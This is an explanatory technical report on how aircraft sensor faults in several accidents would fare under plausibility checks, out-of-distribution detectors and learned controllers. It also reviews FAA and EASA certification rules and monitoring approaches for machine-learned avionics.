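At about 02:11:42 the warning stopped, although the angle of attack was above 40° and the aircraft was falling at 10,000 ft per minute. The measured airspeeds had dropped below 60 knots, and the A330 treats all angle-of-attack readings as invalid below that speed because the airflow is too weak. When a pilot later lowered the nose, the angle decreased, the speeds became valid again and the warning restarted. The aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28, killing all 228 people on board.

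The aircraft was moving faster than the measured airspeeds indicated. If its nose was 15° above the horizon and the angle of attack was 40°, its path was 25° below the horizon. Falling at 10,000 ft per minute along that path requires a true airspeed of about 234 knots, which, if correctly measured, would display as about 130 knots at 35,000 ft. The probes probably read too low because the air met them at such a steep angle. The computers had discarded a correct angle of attack because of these airspeed errors.

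### Six checks on five inputs

The next table applies six checks to the corrupted inputs from four accidents and to that true angle. The entries are inferences from the accident reports and from how each check works, not test results. One detector scores a single instant and the other a stretch of time. The entries assume that both were trained on routine flights with healthy sensors and receive airspeed, altitude, pitch, acceleration and the angle from every vane.

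| Check | Air France 447: airspeed falls to 60 kt | XL Airways 888T: two of three vanes freeze near 4° | Qantas 72: one unit sends 50.6° spikes | Lion Air 610: one of two vanes reads 21° high | Air France 447: true angle above 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Misses: 60 kt is normal on a runway | Misses: 4° is normal | Catches, if applied to each angle and not to the average | Mostly misses: many of the false angles are possible | False alarm: above the A330's 30° limit |
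| Rate | Catches a sudden fall, but could miss a slow one | Misses: the reading doesn't change | Catches: a jump of 48° between samples | Misses: the error is constant | Accepts: the angle rose by less than 1° per second on average |
| Vote | Detects disagreement, but can't find the true speed if two probes are blocked | Fails: the frozen vanes outvote the working one | Median ignores the spike | Detects disagreement, but can't tell which vane is wrong | Accepts, if the vanes agree |
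| Physical cross-check | Catches: 60 kt would require a lift coefficient of nearly 10 | Catches once the aircraft slows | Catches: no matching jump in acceleration | Catches, and identifies the vane | Accepts, if it uses pitch and descent path |
| Single-instant detector | Catches: 60 kt at 35,000 ft is unfamiliar | Misses near cruise, may catch once the aircraft slows | Catches at once | Probably catches: healthy vanes never differ by 21° | False alarm |
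| Detector over time | Catches | Probably catches: the vanes stay still while other signals change | Catches | Probably catches, unless it scores only changes | False alarm, unless it trained on stalls |

The physical cross-check does best, but all the errors in these cases were large, which favours it. An error of 1° or 2° could be within the uncertainty of the estimate. The check also needs other measurements to be correct, and on Malaysia Airlines 124 the acceleration was false. In the stall, the result depends on which relation the engineers choose. An angle of attack of 40° is consistent with the pitch and descent path, but it would look wrong under the lift relation if the engineers used the false airspeed.

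### Unfamiliar data and corrupted data

The frozen angle-of-attack vanes on XL Airways 888T gave corrupted readings that resembled normal data. In steady cruise the readings were roughly correct, so no single sample could reveal the fault. A detector would have to flag that the vanes had stopped moving while pitch and speed changed.

The 50.6° spike on Qantas 72 was both corrupted and unfamiliar, so an out-of-distribution detector would flag it at once, and rejecting the reading would be right. Cases like this can make unfamiliarity look like a good test for corruption.

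Air France 447 shows the danger of rejecting sensor readings only because they are far from those of routine flight. In its stall, the measured angle of attack exceeded 40°, which was further from routine flight than most sensor faults but correct. If a detector trained on routine flights had rejected that reading, the stall warning would have stopped, just as it did under the 60-knot rule. A better test requires evidence of a fault. For example, if Boeing's bird-strike monitor requires a loss of heating current as well as a very high angle, a real stall will not trigger it.

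Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, proves that some of these cases are impossible to separate using one sensor. Leaving out problems in transmission, a reading is

y = x + b + n

where x is the true quantity, b is the sensor's constant or slowly changing error and n is random noise. If x rises by 5 the readings are the same as if b rises by 5, so no test on y alone can tell which happened. The exception is a change too fast for the real quantity, such as an angle of attack that jumps by 48° in a twenty-fifth of a second.

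A slow drift can stay within that speed limit, so identifying it takes a second measurement. Klymenko tested conventional detectors on simulated sensor streams with 2,942 inserted events. With one channel, the method detected 207 sensor drifts but attributed only two of them to the sensor. With a second channel that measured how fast the true quantity was changing, it attributed 198 of 213 to the sensor.

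The method did less well on recordings from industrial equipment. It misclassified 24 of 112 genuine changes in level as sensor faults, because the recorded signals sometimes moved faster than the limit Klymenko had set. This is the same kind of mistake as rejecting the true angle of attack in a stall. The method also detected only 62.5% of stuck sensors in the recordings, compared with 99.6% in the simulated streams, because some channels recorded values in such coarse steps that repeats were normal.

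Even the second channel would not have exposed the faulty vane on Lion Air 610. The vane's error was constant from the start, so the rate of change it measured was correct. Klymenko's method also sets its thresholds from each channel's own early readings, so it would have treated the 21° error as normal. Detecting such an error requires an independent estimate of the angle itself, for example from the lift relation.

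### Sensor faults in learned controllers

Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026), in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, tested 37 sensor faults, including offsets, stuck readings, drift and spikes, on a simulated four-legged robot with a learned controller. A constant error of 0.3 radians (17°) per second in the gyroscope that measures turning stopped the robot from walking as commanded in all 16 runs. This fault resembles the constant sensor error on Lion Air 610.

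The researchers tried a simple unfamiliarity detector, which counted readings more than two standard deviations from normal for that point in the stride. It never raised an alarm in 640 runs with faults. Its threshold was the highest proportion of such readings in any fault-free calibration run, so one rough run could have set it too high. They did not test other thresholds. "Catches" in the table above therefore depends on a threshold that separates the fault from ordinary disturbances.

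Their own method uses a simple model of the controller that adds up each sensor's contribution to every joint command. When a command is abnormal, the method blames the sensor that contributed most to the abnormality and corrects its reading. These are the results when the researchers diagnosed each fault from earlier runs and then repaired it in new ones:

| Sensor chosen for repair | Faults correctly diagnosed, of 37 | Successful walks, of 640 |
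|---|---|---|
| None | – | 259 |
| The one with the most unusual readings | 8 | 248 |
| The one contributing most to abnormal commands | 27 | 429 |
| The one known to be faulty | 37 | 451 |

Repairing the readings of the most unusual sensor was no better than doing nothing. A likely reason is that one false reading makes the robot stagger, and the healthy sensors then correctly measure an unusual motion. Replacing those sensors' readings would discard true data, as happened on Air France 447.

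When the method had to detect and repair faults during the same run, the robot walked in 382 of 640 runs. The method raised no false alarms in 64 fault-free runs. But it could not raise an alarm until about 5.5 seconds after the start, which would be too late for a fault like the one on Qantas 72, where false angle-of-attack data left the pilots without control over pitch for about 1.8 seconds in the first pitch-down and 2.8 seconds in the second. The overall gain is also probably overstated, because the researchers chose ten of the faults partly for the method's early success on them. On the other faults, the method raised the success rate only from 47% to 60%.

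Some detection results support the table's distinction between a single instant and a stretch of time. Mittag and colleagues shuffled the values of some lunar-lander signals over time, so each value was real but appeared at the wrong moment, loosely similar to the mislabelled data on Qantas 72. A detector using statistics over a time window had an AUROC of 0.999. However, they inserted the sensor faults into recordings of completed runs, so the controller never acted on the false data.

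Random noise is an easier test than most accident inputs, because a frozen vane or a constant offset produces errors that are correlated over time. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that leading detectors failed on time-correlated disturbances.

### Discarding, ignoring or correcting a sensor

Some learned controllers respond to unfamiliar data by discarding it. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) tested this on simulated vehicles. The agent predicts what will happen next, measures how much its sensor readings differ from the prediction, and uses the set of sensors whose readings differ least. If it has only one sensor and the data look too corrupted, it acts on its own prediction instead.

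The method preserved performance under noise, glare and blocked views better than the alternatives tested, but at least one sensor always worked in the multi-sensor tests. It could fail if a working sensor measured something the agent had never learned to predict. In an unfamiliar stall, for example, a frozen vane might match the agent's prediction better than a working one.

Other researchers train the controller to cope with faults. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023), a standard learned controller was highly sensitive to one sensor that carried no useful information. A controller trained with random values from that sensor learned to ignore it. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019), a controller could perform extremely poorly with failed sensors unless it had been trained with such failures.

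A controller can safely ignore a sensor only if it can work without that sensor. Stall protection needs the angle of attack, so if the vanes fail, it needs another source for that angle. Training also covers only the faults engineers think to include. Dally and van Kampen (2022), in *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, report that a learned controller for a jet aircraft withstood biased sensor noise, but such noise is normally much smaller than a 21° error.

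A controller can also correct a sensor's error without discarding its data. *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) describes an estimator that calculates the size of a fault and passes it to a learned drone controller. The estimate converges on the true value if the fault is constant and there are no disturbances, and its error stays bounded if the fault changes slowly. The method would therefore suit an offset like the one on Lion Air 610 better than spikes like those on Qantas 72.

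### When a design needs both tests

A conventional control law mainly needs a test for corruption. Engineers can design it for a high angle of attack even if airliners almost never reach one, so a true but rare reading need not be a problem. A learned controller or estimator needs tests for both corruption and unfamiliarity. It can give a wrong output when a false reading looks normal, and also when a true reading is unlike its training data. The right response depends on both results:

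| | True data | Corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Routine cruise: keep using the model | Vanes frozen near 4°: reject those vanes |
| Unfamiliar | Angle above 40° in a stall: keep the data, but switch to a fallback | A 50.6° spike: reject the reading |

The corruption test should come first and use references that do not depend on the learned model. The out-of-distribution detector can then score the data that pass. If the detector raises an alarm, the system should stop using the model's output but keep sending the data to the fallback and the warnings. The fallback must also work in unfamiliar conditions, because that is when the system will switch to it.

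When no independent measurement can show whether an unfamiliar reading is true, the safer assumption depends on what the reading controls. The A330's stall warning uses the highest valid angle of attack and the highest valid Mach number, which both make it sound earlier. This is reasonable for a warning, because a missed stall is usually more dangerous than a false alarm. A function that can push the nose down needs stronger evidence before it acts, because one false angle-of-attack reading could make it endanger an aircraft that is flying normally.

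## What certification rules require of conventional and learned systems

A learned function on an airliner needs approval under the same general rule as a conventional one: section 25.1309 of the US standards for large aircraft, or its close European counterpart, CS 25.1309. The rule limits how often failures may occur and how much harm they may do, but it does not require voting among sensor readings or plausibility checks. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised the US rule, uses "fault tolerance" where the European text has "redundancy" because the FAA did not want to prescribe a particular design.

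### The single-failure rule

No single failure may be catastrophic, and the FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Its examples of shared causes include contamination by fluids, maintenance errors and the failure of a sensor that supplies several systems. The rinse before XL Airways 888T and the single vane that caused several false readings on Lion Air 610 both fit this list. The analysis generally assumes that an outside event such as a bird strike happens, rather than giving it a probability.

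The FAA also warns that a standard analysis of component failures usually covers only the most common ways each part can fail. A monitor might miss a rarer failure, such as an intermittent short circuit. The failure analysis for the Qantas 72 ADIRU similarly did not include repeated spikes.

The ban on single failures applies only to failures that the manufacturer rates as catastrophic. Boeing gave unwanted MCAS activation a lower rating, so the ban did not stop MCAS from relying on a single vane. The 2024 revision wrote the ban explicitly into the rule, but the FAA notes that manufacturers already followed it in practice, so the new wording would not have changed MCAS unless Boeing had changed the rating. The rule shows what regulators demand, but an aircraft's safety also depends on whether the manufacturer's analysis is right.

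### Hidden failures

A latent failure is one that the aircraft does not detect or report when it occurs. Before 2024, the US rule let the FAA certify an aircraft on which a latent failure and one further failure could together cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now eliminate such latent failures where practical, and otherwise minimize how long they can stay hidden.

Stricter conditions apply if two failures would together be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that:

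1. adding more fault tolerance is impractical
2. once one failure is present, the remaining risk of catastrophe is no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour
3. the total probability of the hidden failures is no more than 1 in 1,000.

Suppose a false angle of attack could make some function crash the aircraft, and a monitor prevents this by comparing two vanes. The vane fails once in 10 million hours, roughly the rate in Boeing's records. The monitor fails silently once in a million hours, and mechanics test it every 10,000 hours. Just before a test, the chance that the monitor has already failed is about 1 in 100. The risk of both failures is then

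0.01 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

This meets the limit for a catastrophic failure, but the third condition still rules the design out. Mechanics would have to test the monitor every 1,000 hours.

The extra condition is useful because the failure rate assumed for the vane may be wrong. At KNKT's estimate of one failure per million sensor hours, the risk would be ten times the limit with the longer test interval but still within the limit with the shorter one.

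The FAA originally proposed applying the 1-in-1,000 limit to every latent failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome. Garmin, an avionics company, objected that this would include cases where three, four or five failures had to combine. The FAA moved the wider limit into its guidance as one way to comply with the rule. EASA had adopted similar rules on latent failures in January 2020, so manufacturers selling in Europe already had to meet them.

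### What changed after the MAX

After the two MAX crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. To carry out Section 115 of the Act, which deals with safety assessments, the FAA revised its guidance to emphasise that manufacturers should clearly document certain technical details, failure modes and pilots' response times.

If a safety assessment relies on pilots to respond to a failure, the manufacturer should now check that the aircraft gives the warning in every relevant situation, that pilots recognise it, and that they have a reasonable chance of responding correctly in time. If any of these checks fails, the manufacturer should change the system or the task. The assessment should also consider anything else that could make the response harder. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS left out the stick shaker and the speed and altitude warnings,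 so they would not satisfy this guidance.

The guidance is not legally binding, and a manufacturer can propose another way to comply. The FAA was still carrying out section 115 when it published the revised rule in August 2024. However, related binding rules require that pilots receive timely information about unsafe conditions and an alert whenever the flight controls enter a mode that significantly degrades handling.

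### European rules for learned systems

Conventional software assurance traces each part of a program back to a requirement. Nobody can do this for each of the thousands of weights in a neural network, because the weights come from training rather than from an engineer's choices.

EASA's alternative, learning assurance, relies on evidence about the training data, the training process and the tests. EASA's concept paper applies it to systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them as a team (Level 2). The paper's second issue appeared in March 2024, and EASA has planned a third.

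Developers must first specify the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the model is meant to work. They must then show that their data represent the whole domain and that their tests leave no unsafe gaps in it.

Defining the operational design domain (ODD) is demanding even for a small model. If an airspeed estimator has six inputs and engineers divide the range of each into ten intervals, there are a million combinations. Many are physically impossible, such as an angle of attack of 9° at 272 knots in level cruise, so the ODD also has to specify which combinations can occur. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a method for defining these domains and reports that EASA gives developers no further guidance on doing so.

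EASA published a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA intends it as a common framework for all of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the consultation lasted three months and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. EASA expects this phase of its work to continue until 2027.

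In a 2026 paper for the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, EASA also says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people need training, alerts and workable ways to override the system and recover. This is the same lesson the MAX investigators drew about relying on pilots, applied to learned systems.

### The industry standard and the FAA's roadmap

SAE International, a US-based standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019. It is writing a standard for developing and approving learned systems, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft that August. The target publication date was June 2026 in slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), but 31 December 2026 in EUROCAE's work list. The standard appears to have been a draft still in early December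 2026. It is a process standard, so following it would show that a company had developed a model in an approved way, but not how often the model fails.

The US approach is at an earlier stage. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed after training, from learning systems, which keep changing in service. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned systems, but says current methods for showing compliance are not. For example, engineers may be unable to identify all the ways a neural network can misbehave, which makes a conventional failure analysis difficult. The FAA gives learning systems lower priority and says they need more research.

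The EASA and FAA texts differ most on what should happen during operation:

| | EASA concept paper | FAA roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Define the ODD, and show that the data and tests cover it | Consider the full range of operating conditions before approval |
| Monitoring inputs | Check that inputs stay within the range and distribution for which performance is assured | No requirement; run-time assurance is a research topic |
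| Data outside the domain | Tell the user, and add another layer of protection if the remaining risk is too high | Deal with changed conditions through the normal safety programme for aircraft in service |
| Criticality | Expect limits on functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic | Start with functions whose failure would be minor, and build up from there |

A safety programme for aircraft in service can correct a model only after its operating conditions have changed, which is too late for the first flight that meets an unfamiliar input. EASA's input check could protect that flight. Neither approach replaces the tests for corrupted data, because an angle-of-attack vane frozen at 4° gives a reading well inside any reasonable operational design domain (ODD).

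### Evidence about the model or a monitor around it

People disagree about whether evidence about a learned model could ever justify using it for a critical function, or whether such a model should operate only under a conventional monitor. EASA's learning assurance and the draft industry standard both rely mainly on evidence about how developers build and test the model. Collins Aerospace's work on TaxiNet instead used monitors to keep the aircraft safe when the network failed. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable. The association objects to relying on a model nobody can explain, but does not necessarily endorse monitors.

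The best argument for relying on evidence about the model is that a conventional monitor may not exist. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives the example of perception in poor visibility, which conventional engineering cannot readily handle. If no conventional program can find the runway in fog, none may be able to detect when a network has located it incorrectly. In discussing run-time assurance, the FAA raises the related question of why the backup should not be used all the time if it can guarantee safe performance.

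A backup can be safe without being able to do the whole job. TaxiNet's monitors could stop the aircraft but not complete the taxi. Likewise, a simple controller might be able to climb away from a runway even if it could not land there.

The main advantage of a monitor is that the model needs less testing. Showing by testing alone that a model causes a catastrophe less than once in a billion hours would take about 3 billion failure-free hours. If regulators applied the latent-failure rule to a model and its monitor, and the chance that the monitor had silently failed was 1 in 1,000, the model would need a dangerous error rate below one in a million hours. Showing that would take about 3 million failure-free hours, which a large simulation programme could manage if its simulations were realistic enough.

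This calculation assumes that the monitor works whenever it has not failed, and that its failures are independent of the model's errors. It also treats a wrong output from the model as a failure with a known rate. The FAA's limits on failure rates do not cover design or software errors, and the roadmap leaves open whether a network's wrong outputs count as failures or as design or software errors.

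The case for a monitor is stronger for now, provided there is a safe fallback and the monitor has independent data. Without those, a monitor adds little, and the evidence about the model is not yet good enough for the most critical functions. In its roadmap, the FAA suggested that agreed methods for such functions might be possible between 2027 and 2029. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US research project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify learned systems with confidence.

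Learning assurance and monitoring can also be combined. EASA asks developers to add a layer of protection when learning assurance leaves too much risk, and a monitor could provide that protection.

### How good a detector must be

None of these texts gives a minimum detection rate or a maximum false-alarm rate for an out-of-distribution detector, and the FAA's guidance for conventional monitors gives no general figures either. Under that guidance, manufacturers should detect as many real failures as possible with as few false alarms as possible, and match the monitor's reliability to the function it protects.

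For a conventional sensor, engineers can work out the required detection rate from the failure rate. If a vane fails once in a million hours and an undetected failure would be catastrophic, the monitor may miss no more than 1 failure in 1,000.

The same calculation for an out-of-distribution detector requires the rate at which the model will meet unfamiliar inputs that make it dangerously wrong, and nobody knows that rate. If this happens once in 100,000 hours, the detector can miss no more than 1 in 10,000 of those inputs. If it happens once in 1,000 hours, the detector can miss no more than 1 in a million. In the tests on photographs, even the best detector missed more than 1 in 100 on the easiest set.

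Applicants therefore have to agree on such figures with the regulator for each project. In the United States, they do this through issue papers, which record each project's criteria. The FAA planned to use experience from several projects to write more general position papers, starting in early 2026, but set no date for formal guidance.
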